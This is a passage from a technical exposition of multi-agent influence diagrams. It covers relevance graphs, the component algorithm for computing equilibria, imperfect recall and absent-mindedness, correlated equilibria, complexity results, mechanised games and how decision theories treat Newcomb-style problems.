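A relevance graph shows these results with an arrow from each decision to those it is relevant to:

```
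CallTreeDoctor ───> BuildPatio ───> PoisonTree
      │                                 ▲
      └─────────────────────────────────┘
```

The graph has no cycle, even though this is not a game of perfect information. Its arrows also don't follow the order of play. Bob's call is relevant to a decision that comes later, while the patio is relevant to one that comes earlier. (The 2001 paper draws relevance arrows in the opposite direction. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, explain that the 2003 version reversed them so that a decision's parents are the decisions it relies on, much like parents in a Bayesian network.)

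Small changes to the story would change this result. If Alice forgot whether she had poisoned the tree, PoisonTree would become relevant to BuildPatio through TreeSick and TreeDead, and her two decisions would form a cycle. If a poisoned tree were more likely to die than one with an ordinary disease, there would be a direct arrow from PoisonTree to TreeDead. Bob would then need to know Alice's rule, as well as whether the tree is sick, to judge how likely it was that she had poisoned it and so how much good a doctor could do.

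### Soundness and completeness

Koller and Milch prove that the s-reachability test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if D′ is not s-reachable from D, then D′ is not relevant to D, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Completeness means that if D′ is s-reachable from D, then D′ is relevant to D in at least one game with the same graph.

Soundness follows from the condition for an optimal rule. Suppose δ is optimal for π, and we change only the rule at a decision D′ that is not s-reachable from D. The values Q(d, pa) stay the same. We can keep δ in every context that was already possible, and pick an option with the highest Q in any context that the change makes possible. This rule is optimal for the new profile and agrees with δ wherever the definition requires it to, so D′ is not relevant to D. This argument depends on the extra clause. Under the 2001 definition the theorem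 is strictly speaking false, and the river game with a sensor is a counterexample.

Completeness is weaker because particular payoffs can remove a dependence that the arrows allow. Suppose that in the river game without a sensor, the agency gets 1 from every inspection. Inspecting is then better than staying away both when the factory treats its waste (1 against 0) and when it dumps (1 against −2). The agency should always inspect, so the factory's policy is irrelevant to its decision. But the factory's decision is still s-reachable, because the arrows are the same as in the original game, where the factory's policy did matter. Any test based only on the graph must give the same answer for both games, and that answer has to be "possibly relevant" to be correct for the original game.

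For this reason, Koller and Milch call s-reachability the most precise graphical criterion possible. Its only errors are false positives, in which it marks a rule as relevant to an agent's decision when the rule doesn't matter. Hammond and colleagues state the result as an "if and only if", which is correct for graphs but not for every individual game.

### Why relevance has a direction

D-separation is symmetric, so if X is independent of Z given Y, then Z is independent of X given Y. S-reachability uses d-separation but isn't symmetric, because swapping D and D′ changes all the inputs to the test. The test for whether D′ is relevant to D uses what the agent making decision D knows and wants, while the reverse test uses what the agent making decision D′ knows and wants.

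In an example from *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, two self-driving taxis stop, one after the other, outside one of two neighbouring hotels. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. The second taxi can see where the first has stopped. If that is the expensive hotel, the second gets a payoff of 3 at the cheap hotel and 2 at the expensive one, so it should choose the cheap one regardless of the first taxi's policy. The first taxi's best choice, however, depends on the second's policy. If the second always goes to the expensive hotel, the first should stop at the cheap one.

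### Why irrelevant decisions stay irrelevant together

If neither D₂ nor D₃ is relevant to D₁, could changing the decision rules at both still affect the best choice at D₁? There is some reason to suspect so, because probabilities can behave this way. When two fair coins are tossed, knowing either result alone doesn't change the probability that they match, but knowing both determines whether they do.

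In a game where Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin and Carol bets on whether the sides match, Alice's decision is relevant to Carol's. The definition of relevance covers all policy profiles, including those where Bob always shows heads and Carol's best bet therefore depends on Alice's rule. This makes Alice's decision relevant even though her rule doesn't affect the probability of a match when Bob tosses his coin, which is one half whatever she does. Bob's decision is relevant to Carol's by the same reasoning. With three decisions, D₂ is irrelevant to D₁ only if changing the rule at D₂ makes no difference at D₁, whatever the rule at D₃ is.

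Koller and Milch use this to prove that decisions that are each irrelevant to a given decision are also jointly irrelevant to it. If a rule δ for the given decision is optimal for some profile, it stays optimal after the rule at D₂ changes, because D₂ is irrelevant in every profile. It stays optimal after the rule at D₃ also changes, for the same reason. By induction, δ stays optimal after changes at any number of irrelevant decisions.

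Contexts of probability zero complicate this argument, because under the later definition one may have to adjust δ at each step in contexts that did not arise before. Milch and Koller avoid the problem by considering only fully mixed profiles, in which every option has positive probability in every context. If two such profiles differ only at decisions that D does not rely on, exactly the same rules are optimal at D under both. The same conclusion follows more directly from the graph. D-separation is defined path by path, so if no single dummy parent has an open path to the agent's utilities, the whole set has none.

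## Relevance graphs, memory and the computation of equilibria

A relevance graph shows the order in which to solve a game's decisions. The graph for the Tree Killer game has no cycle, so one can find the best rule for Bob's decision first, then for Alice's patio, and then for the poisoning. Each step depends only on rules that have already been found. Many games have relevance graphs with cycles, and Koller and Milch handle these by grouping decisions that depend on one another and solving each group as a small game.

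### Solving one component at a time

A strongly connected component of a directed graph is a maximal set of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other by following the arrows. In the river game, the factory's and the agency's decisions form a single component without a sensor and two separate components with a perfect one. If we shrink every component to a single point, the resulting graph has no cycles, because any components on a cycle would together form a single component.

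Koller and Milch's algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw the relevance graph using s-reachability, and find its components.
2. Put the components in an order such that each one comes after all the components that are relevant to it.
3. Give every decision an arbitrary fully mixed rule.
4. Take the first component and treat all decisions outside it as chance variables that follow their current rules. Convert this smaller MAID into a game tree and find a Nash equilibrium with an ordinary solver.
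5. Replace the rules in that component with the equilibrium rules, and do the same for the next component.
6. After the last component, output all the rules.

Fox gives an example in which three players each place a coin heads or tails up at the same time. Players 2 and 3 play matching pennies, where one of them wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Player 1 gets 1 if all three coins show heads, and 0 otherwise. Player 1's choice doesn't affect the payoffs of players 2 and 3, so their two decisions form the first component. Its only equilibrium is for each of them to choose heads with probability 1/2. Player 1 can then expect 1/4 from heads and 0 from tails, and chooses heads.

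The river game with a sensor shows why the starting rules should be fully mixed. The algorithm solves for the agency first. If the factory's starting rule were always to treat its waste, the algorithm might choose "never inspect" for the agency. The factory's best response would then be to dump, and the agency would want to change its rule. If the starting rule instead gives dumping any positive probability, the agency's only best rule is to follow the sensor. The factory then treats its waste, and the result is an equilibrium.

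### Why the result is an equilibrium

When the algorithm solves a component, all the rules relevant to it are already final. Each rule that changes afterwards is irrelevant to every decision in the component, so these rules are also jointly irrelevant. The component's rules are therefore still optimal when the algorithm ends, and no agent can gain by changing the rule at a single decision.

An agent might still gain by changing several rules at once. Suppose an agent chooses A or B twice, and has forgotten the first choice when making the second. Choosing A twice yields 2, choosing B twice yields 1, and any other combination yields 0. If the agent's policy is to choose B both times, changing either choice alone reduces the payoff from 1 to 0, but changing both raises it to 2.

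Koller and Milch exclude such cases by assuming perfect recall. If an agent knows an earlier decision and everything it knew when making it, this knowledge blocks every path from the earlier rule to the payoffs that the later decision can affect. The earlier rule is therefore irrelevant to the later decision. Suppose that an agent departs from the algorithm's output at several decisions. At the last of these, none of the agent's other changes is relevant, so the original rule is still optimal and the agent loses nothing by going back to it. The same is then true of each earlier decision in turn, so the original policy was at least as good as the new one. For changes that span several components, Koller and Milch use the same argument, starting with the component that the algorithm solved first.

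The algorithm returns one equilibrium, even if the game has several. Fox describes PyCID, an open-source Python library that extends the method to find almost all subgame perfect equilibria. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its policies also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that one can solve on its own.

### The Road game and other timings

In the Road game, the best rule for a plot depends on the rules for the plot across the road and the plot directly south. It doesn't depend on the rules for the plots to the north, because the agent can see what is already there. The components are therefore pairs of facing plots, and the algorithm works from the southernmost pair northwards. With 34 agents there are 17 pairs. The tree for each pair branches on at most six variables (two visible plots, two pieces of private information and two decisions), so it has at most 3⁶ = 729 leaves.

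Koller and Milch solved these small trees with Gambit, a standard program for computing equilibria. The total time grew polynomially with the number of plots. Solving the game with 34 agents, whose full tree has 3⁶⁸ leaves, took about an hour and 21 minutes in 2001. Koller and Milch considered the game infeasible for standard methods even with a few agents, so they had no running times for comparison.

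Fox compares the running times of the MAID and the game tree directly, by adding more pairs of matching-pennies players to the game with three coins. With nine players, solving the MAID was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree, with PyCID and Gambit on the same machine. This game suits the method unusually well because it splits into pairs, while the tree, in which all nine moves are simultaneous, has no part that a tree solver can treat separately. Fox expects the two running times to be similar for games where neither representation can be split.

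### When all decisions are in one component

If the agents in the Road game couldn't see the plots to the north, each decision rule would depend on the rules for the neighbours on both sides as well as the one across the road. All the decisions would then be in one component, and the algorithm would have to solve the full game tree. The MAID would still describe the game compactly, but the relevance graph would no longer help to solve it. Koller and Milch called how to use structure within a component their most pressing open algorithmic question.

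*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2003) adapts a method that Govindan and Wilson developed for payoff tables and game trees. The method first raises the payoffs with bonuses large enough to make the equilibrium obvious. It then gradually removes the bonuses and tracks how the equilibrium changes.

For example, in the river game without a sensor, suppose the factory receives a bonus b for treating its waste. If b is above 2, the factory always treats its waste and the agency never inspects. When b reaches 2, the factory becomes indifferent between treating and dumping, and the probability of dumping can rise from 0 to 1/4. At 1/4, the agency also becomes indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. As b falls further, the agency has to inspect with probability (2 − b)/6 to keep the factory indifferent. When b reaches 0, this probability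 is 1/3, and we have the equilibrium of the original game.

Following such a path in a large game requires the Jacobian, a table of how fast each agent's payoff from each option changes with a small change in any rule. Blum and colleagues use the independences in the graph to compute it quickly, so they can exploit structure even when the relevance graph has only one component. The method always finds at least one equilibrium and may find more. According to *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, Gambit's solvers of the Govindan–Wilson type build on software by Blum and Shelton.

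### Ignorable information

One can also make a game smaller before solving it. Hammond and colleagues point out that one can often remove some of the arrows into decisions, because they carry information the agents don't need. Milch and Koller call such information ignorable.

Suppose the agency in the river game has a perfect sensor, and also knows whether it rained, whether the factory ran a night shift and whether it is a weekday. Once the agency has seen the sensor reading, these three facts don't affect its best choice. But including them increases the number of decision contexts from two to 16, and the number of pure policies from four to 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

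An equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original one. If nobody else responds to the extra facts, and they add no information about the agency's own payoff, the agency cannot gain by responding to them either.

However, the original game may have equilibria that the smaller one lacks. Suppose two friends have to choose between the theatre and a football match without contacting each other. If they go to different places, both get 0. If they both go to the theatre, the first friend gets 2 and the second gets 1, and if they both go to the match, the payoffs are reversed. Both have just seen the same coin toss on television. They are in equilibrium if both go to the theatre on heads and to the match on tails, which gives each an expected payoff of 3/2. The toss has no effect on the payoffs, so each friend can ignore it if the other does. But if we remove the arrows from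 the toss to the two decisions, this equilibrium disappears. The only remaining equilibrium that treats the friends equally gives each an expected payoff of 2/3, because they miss each other more often than not. Removing ignorable information is therefore safe for finding some equilibrium, but not for finding everything that rational agents might do.

### Perfect and sufficient recall

An agent has perfect recall if we can order its decisions so that, at each one, it knows all its earlier decisions and everything it knew when making them. In the Tree Killer game, Alice has perfect recall because she has observed nothing when she decides whether to poison the tree, and she remembers that decision when she decides whether to build the patio.

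The proof for the component algorithm uses this assumption only to put an agent's decisions in an order where earlier ones are irrelevant to later ones. Such an order exists whenever the relevance graph restricted to the agent's own decisions has no cycles, a weaker condition called sufficient recall.

For example, suppose a gardener hears the weather forecast in the morning and decides whether to plant out some seedlings. The payoff from planting depends on the forecast. In the evening, the gardener can see whether the seedlings are outside but has forgotten the forecast, and must decide whether to cover them. The payoff from covering depends only on whether the seedlings are outside, so the planting rule is irrelevant to the evening decision. The gardener therefore has sufficient recall, despite not having perfect recall.

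If the payoff from covering also depended on the forecast, the gardener would have to infer the forecast from whether the seedlings were outside, which would require knowing the morning's rule. The covering rule would still be relevant to the planting decision, so the two decisions would form a cycle.

Fox uses a graph of this shape to show that sufficient recall, unlike perfect recall, does not guarantee that every mixed policy has an equivalent behavioural policy, meaning one that gives each outcome the same probability as the mixed policy does. Suppose that good and bad forecasts are equally likely, and that the gardener tosses a coin at breakfast and remembers the result all day. On heads, the gardener plants only after a good forecast and covers any seedlings that are outside. On tails, the gardener always plants and never covers. The gardener then covers planted seedlings half the time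 after a good forecast but never after a bad one. No behavioural policy can produce this pattern, because the evening decision to cover cannot depend on the forecast.

But the difference doesn't affect the gardener's expected payoff. A behavioural policy can achieve the same payoff by always planting after a good forecast, planting half the time after a bad one, and covering planted seedlings one time in three.

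Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, list three conditions under which different kinds of equilibrium must exist:

| Condition | An equilibrium always exists in |
|---|---|
| Sufficient information: the relevance graph for all agents' decisions has no cycle | pure policies |
| Sufficient recall: no agent's own decisions form a cycle | behavioural policies |
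| None | mixed policies |

With sufficient information, each component contains one decision, and there is always a best rule for it that doesn't randomise. In an example from the paper, a self-driving taxi decides whether to offer Alice a discount, depending on whether it has completed its quota of journeys. Alice sees the price but not the number of journeys. She cares only about the price and whether she takes the ride, so she doesn't need to know the taxi's rule. The taxi does need to know hers. The relevance graph therefore has no cycle, and the game has an equilibrium in pure policies even though Alice doesn't know everything that has happened. (Fox's thesis repeats the claim about "Example 1", which there is the job-market game. That game's relevance graph does have a cycle.)

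### A game without a behavioural equilibrium

Fox and colleagues use a version of matching pennies to show what can go wrong without sufficient recall. Alice chooses heads or tails. Bob submits a choice in advance and has to confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices differ, he forfeits and loses 1 to Alice. If his choices are the same, Alice wins 1 from him when their coins match, and he wins 1 from her when they don't.

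If Alice chooses heads more than half the time, Bob's best policy is to choose tails both times. But if he does that, Alice should always choose tails. If she chooses tails more than half the time, the same argument applies with heads and tails swapped.

In the remaining case, Alice chooses each side half the time. Bob then expects 0 from choosing heads twice or tails twice, and −1 whenever he forfeits. Randomising at either decision risks a forfeit, so his only best behavioural policies are always heads and always tails. But Alice could do better than a fair coin against either of them. The game therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

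The game does have a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies. Bob tosses a coin before his first choice and uses the result for both choices, while Alice tosses a coin of her own. Each has an expected payoff of 0, and neither can gain by changing policy alone.

The usual proof that an equilibrium exists, based on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, requires that any average of two best responses is also a best response. Bob's behavioural policies don't meet this requirement. Always playing heads and always playing tails are both best responses to Alice's fair coin, but if we average the two policies' rules at each decision, Bob tosses a separate coin each time. He then forfeits half the time, and his expected payoff is −1/2.

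A mixed policy solves the problem by giving Bob a kind of memory. Fox and colleagues represent this with an extra variable that holds the result of the initial randomisation and has arrows to all of Bob's decisions. Whether Bob can use such a policy depends on his actual abilities. If he can write down the result of a coin toss, he could presumably write down his first choice too. Mixed policies can also be far larger than behavioural ones, because they assign a probability to every complete pure policy.

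### Absent-mindedness

Bob forgets what he chose, but he knows whether he is submitting or confirming. An absent-minded agent, by contrast, doesn't know whether it has already made a decision, so a single path through the game tree passes through the same information set twice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats absent-mindedness as a special kind of imperfect recall. It defines an agent as having perfect recall if, for each of the agent's information sets, every path to that set passes through the same sequence of the agent's own information sets and actions.

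The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. A driver on a motorway passes two exits, and cannot tell on reaching one whether it is the first or the second. Taking the first exit yields 0, taking the second yields 4, and driving on past both yields 1. Because the two exits look the same, the driver must use the same rule at both. If the driver exits with probability e each time, the expected payoff is

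4e(1 − e) + (1 − e)² = (1 − e)(1 + 3e)

The expected payoff is highest at e = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Of the pure policies, always exiting yields 0 and never exiting yields 1. A mixed policy chooses between these two at the start of the journey, so it can't yield more than 1. The driver does better by randomising separately at each exit, because that is the only way to pass the first exit and take the second.

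This never happens to an agent who is merely forgetful. Fox and colleagues prove that such an agent always has a pure policy at least as good as any behavioural policy, when the other agents' policies are fixed. The agent's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each decision, so the agent can replace the randomisation with the best option, one decision at a time. The driver's payoff contains e², so it isn't linear and the argument doesn't apply.

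In an ordinary MAID, forgetfulness and absent-mindedness can both appear as the same missing arrows between an agent's decisions. To distinguish them, Fox and colleagues add a variable for each decision rule. Forgetful Bob has two rule variables, one for each decision, while the absent-minded driver has one that governs the decisions at both exits. Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same options and the same possible observations.

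Absent-mindedness can also prevent a behavioural equilibrium. In another version of matching pennies, Bob's coin starts heads up, and he chooses whether to turn it over. If he leaves it, he later sees heads, can't remember whether he has already decided, and decides again. Turning the coin at that point costs him 2, which goes to Alice. Let p be the probability that he leaves the coin whenever he sees heads. It then ends up heads with probability p² and tails after the first decision with probability 1 − p, and he pays the penalty with probability p(1 − p). If Alice chooses heads with probability α, Bob expects

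(2α − 1)(1 − p − p²) − 2p(1 − p)

For any α, this curve bends upwards as p varies, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Bob therefore never randomises in equilibrium. But if he always leaves the coin or always turns it, Alice will match him, and he will want to switch. (The proof in the paper uses the wrong probabilities and, in one place, a penalty of 10 instead of 2, but its conclusion is correct.)

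Every game has an equilibrium in mixed policies, but for absent-minded agents that equilibrium may be stable only because the definition excludes something the agent could do. The driver is the only agent in the game, and never exiting is an equilibrium if the driver can choose only among mixed policies. It yields 1, although a driver who can randomise at each exit can get 4/3 on average. Fox and colleagues also consider behavioural mixtures, in which an agent randomises both at the start and at each decision.

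### Two kinds of correlated equilibrium

A mixed policy lets one agent coordinate its own decisions through a shared source of randomness. In a correlated equilibrium, different agents share the source. A mediator draws a pure policy profile from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation. If the recommendations are public, as with the friends' coin toss, the mediator can achieve any weighted average of the Nash equilibrium payoffs. Private recommendations can sometimes achieve payoffs outside that range.

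Fox and colleagues also define a MAID correlated equilibrium, based on von Stengel and Forges's version for game trees. The mediator gives each agent a recommendation only when the agent reaches a decision, and only for the context it is in, rather than revealing the agent's whole policy at the start. An agent that ignores a recommendation receives no more of them.

A hiring game in which university is replaced by a free signal shows how much this can matter. Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and knows which. She sends Bob one of two signals, and he decides whether to hire her. If he hires her, the payoffs to Alice and Bob are 4 and 10 if she is hard-working, and 6 and 0 if she is lazy. If he rejects her, they get 0 and 6. Bob therefore wants to hire her only if she is hard-working with probability above 3/5.

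In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, Alice learns the signal recommended for each temperament. If one signal were more likely to get her the job, she would send it whether she was hard-working or lazy. Both types must therefore have the same chance of being hired, so Bob expects 5 if he hires and 6 if he rejects. He never hires, and Alice gets 0 while Bob gets 6.

If the mediator gives each recommendation only when the player reaches that decision, it can pick one of the signals at random as a password and reveal it to Alice only if she is hard-working. If she is lazy, she gets a random recommendation, which matches the password half the time. The mediator advises Bob to hire exactly when he sees the password. An applicant who uses it is hard-working with probability 2/3, so Bob expects 20/3 from hiring, compared with 6 from not hiring. An applicant who doesn't use it must be lazy. Over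 the whole game, Alice's expected payoff is 7/2 and Bob's is 13/2, both higher than in any ordinary correlated equilibrium.

This works only if the mediator can tell whether Alice is hard-working. If the mediator had to take her word for it, she would claim to be hard-working either way to learn the password. In practice, an employer with access to such a mediator might instead ask for its opinion of the applicant.

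A MAID correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than an ordinary correlated equilibrium. Fox and colleagues show that one can be found in polynomial time if all agents have sufficient recall and the graph has bounded treewidth. (Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree.) When they wrote, it was still unknown whether a polynomial-time method exists for ordinary correlated equilibria in MAIDs.

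### How hard the computations are

Fox and colleagues also examine three yes-or-no questions about behavioural policies:

| Question | In general | With bounded treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent get more than a given payoff against fixed policies? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is a given policy profile a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does the game have a Nash equilibrium? | NEXPTIME-hard | no separate result |

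NP covers problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, even if finding one may be slow. PP covers questions about whether a probability exceeds some threshold, which can be hard to answer in a large Bayesian network. The first question combines both difficulties, since it requires finding a good policy among many and computing the expected payoff of each candidate. The second requires ruling out every profitable change of policy. The third is harder still, but sufficient recall makes it trivial because the answer is then always yes.

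Bounded treewidth makes it quick to evaluate a policy, but an agent with many decisions may still have too many policies to compare. An agent with few decisions, each with few parents, has few policies to compare, but evaluating each one may be slow. Fox and colleagues conclude that finding a best response is generally tractable only if probabilities are easy to compute and the agent has a limited number of decisions. If best responses are easy to find, each decision has few parents and the game has sufficient information, solving the decisions in order finds a pure equilibrium in polynomial time.

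Without sufficient information, agents may need mixed policies, and finding an equilibrium in mixed policies is PPAD-hard, even for ordinary payoff tables. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a general polynomial-time method for finding one.

These results all concern the worst case, so they don't contradict the Road timings. Each decision in the Road example has at most three parents, and no component contains more than two decisions.

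### Teams and Markov games

Imperfect recall can describe groups and machines as well as forgetful people. Fox and colleagues give the example of a team whose members share a goal but can't always communicate. If we treat the team as one agent, it "forgets" whatever one member knows and another doesn't. The team is absent-minded if its members can't tell whether their colleagues have already acted. Mixed policies are more natural for a team than for a single forgetful person, because the members can toss a coin and agree on a joint plan before they separate.

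The other example is a Markov game. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and the current state and the actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A learning agent often has to use a memoryless, stationary policy, which means it chooses every action by the same rule, based only on the current state. Such an agent is absent-minded in the same sense as the driver, because one rule governs many decisions.

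An equilibrium in such policies may therefore not exist, and Fox and colleagues cite a known counterexample among games of infinite length. They attribute the problem to the shared rule, since a behavioural equilibrium is guaranteed if the agents can use a different rule at each step. But in 1964, A. M. Fink proved that a Markov game always has a stationary equilibrium if there are finitely many agents, states and actions, everyone observes the state, and the agents discount future payoffs.

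## Mechanised games and rationality relations

The arrows in a MAID show how its variables depend on one another once every agent has a policy, but not how the policies depend on the payoffs, the probabilities and each other. Suppose that nobody in the job-market game goes to university. The firm prefers to hire if the probability that an applicant is hard-working is above 1/3, so it should hire everybody if half of all workers are hard-working and nobody if only a quarter are. The firm's policy therefore depends on the proportion of hard workers, which is not a variable in the MAID.

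### Mechanism variables

Hammond and colleagues make these dependencies explicit by giving every variable an extra parent, called its mechanism variable. For a decision D, the mechanism variable Π_D represents the decision rule, and for any other variable V, Θ_V represents the probability table. A mechanised game also has arrows into each Π_D from the mechanisms that the agent takes into account when choosing that rule. No arrows lead into the Θ variables, because the modeller fixes their values.

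The mechanised job-market game has the five original variables (T, D¹, D², U¹ and U²) and five mechanism variables, each with an arrow to its own variable. Each of the two decision rules could also depend on the four other mechanisms, which allows eight further arrows. If the worker and the firm play best responses to each other, six of these remain:

```
Θ_T, Θ_U¹, Π_D²  ───>  Π_D¹   (the worker's rule)
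Θ_T, Θ_U², Π_D¹  ───>  Π_D²   (the firm's rule)
```

The worker needs to know their own payoffs and the firm's hiring rule. The firm needs to know its own payoffs, how common hard workers are, and the worker's rule, which determines what a degree reveals about temperament. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs, because these matter only through the other's rule. (The arrow from Θ_T to the worker's rule is less obvious, and the discussion of relevance below explains it.)

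Once all the mechanisms have values, the original variables form an ordinary Bayesian network, as in a MAID with its policies filled in.

### Why rationality is a relation

A mechanised game also needs an assumption about how agents choose their decision rules. For each combination of values of Π_D's parents, a rationality relation r_D lists the decision rules that the agent may choose, and there must always be at least one. Under the best-response relation, the agent may choose any rule that maximises its expected utility with all the other mechanisms held fixed.

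A function would allow exactly one rule, but agents are often indifferent between several. For example, in the equilibrium where only half of hard-working people go to university, the firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting non-graduates, so any probability of hiring them is a best response.

Choosing one of these arbitrarily can remove equilibria. If the firm always hired when indifferent, the only equilibrium left would be the one where nobody goes to university and the firm would hire anyone. If it always rejected when indifferent, there would also be an equilibrium where everybody goes. In the river game without a sensor, the only equilibrium requires both sides to randomise, so there would be no equilibrium if each side always broke ties in favour of one action.

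### Rational outcomes

A rational outcome is a policy profile that satisfies every rationality relation in the game. If each agent has only one decision, its policy is a single rule, so the best-response relations are satisfied exactly when no agent can gain by changing its own policy. The rational outcomes are then the Nash equilibria. In the job-market game, these are the three families found earlier.

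When agents have several decisions, every Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies is still a rational outcome, but a rational outcome may not be an equilibrium, because each rationality relation considers changes at only one decision. For example, the matching-pennies game with forgetful Bob has no equilibrium in behavioural policies, but it has a rational outcome in which Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob tosses a separate fair coin for each of his two choices. Bob gains nothing by changing only one of his decision rules while the other stays random, but he would do better by choosing heads both times.

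Perfect recall doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent can stay out of a game and get 1, or enter and then choose between 2 and 0. Staying out while planning to choose 0 satisfies both relations, because entering without changing the plan yields 0 and changing the plan without entering makes no difference. Hammond and colleagues also define a stricter relation that rules out the plan to choose 0. It requires a best response in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can be solved without knowing how the rest is played.

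Relations can also describe agents that don't optimise. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that "satisfice", accepting any rule whose expected utility is within some ε of the maximum. In the river game without a sensor, if ε = 1, one rational outcome is that the factory always treats its waste and the agency always inspects. The factory is playing its best response. The agency gets −1 when it could get 0 by staying away, but this shortfall is no larger than ε. For any ε below 1, no pair of pure policies is a rational outcome.

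"Rational" here describes whatever behaviour the modeller assumes. A rationality relation could equally describe agents that choose at random or minimise their own payoff.

### Relevance depends on the relation

Under a given rationality relation, a mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change which rules the relation allows. For example, if the firm habitually hires graduates and nobody else, no mechanism is relevant to its rule.

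Under best response, the distribution of temperament, Θ_T, is relevant to the worker's rule, even though workers know their own temperament. Suppose the firm hires every graduate and half of the non-graduates. A degree then raises the expected wage by 5/2, which is more than it costs either type of worker. If both types exist, the only best response is for everyone to go to university. If all workers are hard-working, the rule "go only if hard-working" is also a best response, because there are no lazy workers for it to harm. The set of best responses therefore depends on Θ_T.

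The extra clause in the definition of s-relevance excludes this change, because "always go" is optimal for both distributions and agrees with "go only if hard-working" in every context that occurs when all workers are hard-working. That leaves five of the six arrows. In the equilibria where nobody goes to university, the firm has the same kind of freedom in how it treats graduates.

The corresponding test on the graph has two parts. A mechanism is relevant under best response if it passes the s-reachability test, or if it has an open path to the parents of the decision when nothing is observed. The second part detects whether the mechanism can affect the probability of a decision context. (The agent must also have some utility variable that the decision can affect.)

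Under satisficing, the distribution of worker types matters even when both types exist. With the same hiring rule, a lazy worker who stays away loses 5/2 − 2 = 1/2. The rule "go only if hard-working" therefore reduces the worker's expected utility by 1/2 times the proportion of lazy workers. If ε = 1/10, this rule is acceptable when at most a fifth of workers are lazy.

Hammond and colleagues give a general method for finding such tests. The first step is to identify a minimal set of probabilities that determines which rules the relation allows. For s-relevance, the set consists of the probabilities of the agent's downstream utilities, given its choice and what it knows. For best response, the set also includes the probabilities of the decision contexts. A mechanism is relevant if its variable is a requisite probability node for any probability in the set.

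### Mechanisms that are not independent

Strategic agents violate the usual assumption that one can change a causal mechanism without altering the others. If the proportion of hard workers falls from a half to a quarter, the firm may change its hiring rule, and an analyst who estimated the old rule from past data would predict the wrong number of hires.

*Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) raises this problem for work by Bottou and colleagues on the Bing search engine. They drew a causal graph with variables such as queries, bids and prices, and used past data to predict how changing the scoring of adverts would affect revenue. Their method requires the rest of the system to follow the same equations after the change. But if advertisers respond to the new scoring by bidding differently, the equation for bids changes too.

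In a mechanised game, the Θ variables are still independent of one another, while the decision rules can depend on them and on each other. (A rule that changes when its consequences change is also a sign that can help to find agents in data.)

### What a cycle means

In the job-market game, the two decision rules form a cycle, which means only that each rule has to be rational given the other. The original variables still form an acyclic graph in which education comes before hiring, so the firm's decision to hire somebody doesn't cause that person to have gone to university. There may be one solution, many or none. One can therefore think of a mechanised game as a set of Bayesian networks, one for each rational outcome.

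Cyclic causal models can also have several solutions or none. In most of them, each variable is a function of its parents, whereas a rationality relation can allow several decision rules for the same parent values. The closest match is a relational causal model with cycles, which other researchers developed at about the same time but did not apply to games.

Settable systems handle cycles by splitting each variable into a "response" and a "setting". In the river game, the agency's response would be the inspection rate that its procedure produces, and the setting would be the rate that the factory faces. According to Hammond and colleagues, a settable system explicitly includes the algorithm agents use to choose and the procedure that selects one equilibrium from many. This could give a single answer for the worker's expected payoff in the job-market game, where a causal game gives the set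 {5, 4, 7/2}. The single answer is more useful if one knows the algorithm, for instance because the agents are programs with a known learning process. Otherwise, the set better reflects what one knows.

### Decision theories in mechanised graphs

Under the best-response relation, an agent compares its decision rules with all other mechanisms held fixed. This is questionable if another mechanism depends on the agent's rule, as when someone has predicted what the agent will do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that the main decision theories for such cases differ in which variable they condition or intervene on.

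Their first example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the mechanised graph, the decision D and the prediction P both have arrows to the payoff U, and the agent's decision rule Π_D has arrows to D and to the mechanism behind P.

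Evidential decision theory conditions on D. The choice is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction, which gives taking one box an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from Π_D. The choice is then no longer evidence about the prediction, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Functional decision theory intervenes on Π_D, which also changes the prediction, so it recommends taking one box.

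In a second version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. In a third problem, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories:

| Theory | Maximises the expected utility given | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent, million visible | Copy of itself |
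|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | D and observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | do(D) and observations | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | do(D) and observations, logical graph | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Π_D | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | do(Π_D) | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | do(Π_D), logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

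(One sentence in the paper has causal decision theory taking one box in the transparent version, but its formula and summary table both give two.)

"Updateless" theories choose a whole rule without conditioning on what the agent has seen. With transparent boxes, an agent who sees the million can gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. But an agent whose rule is to take both will rarely see the million, and expects $11,000. An agent whose rule is to take only the million when it is there, and the $1,000 when it isn't, expects $990,010.

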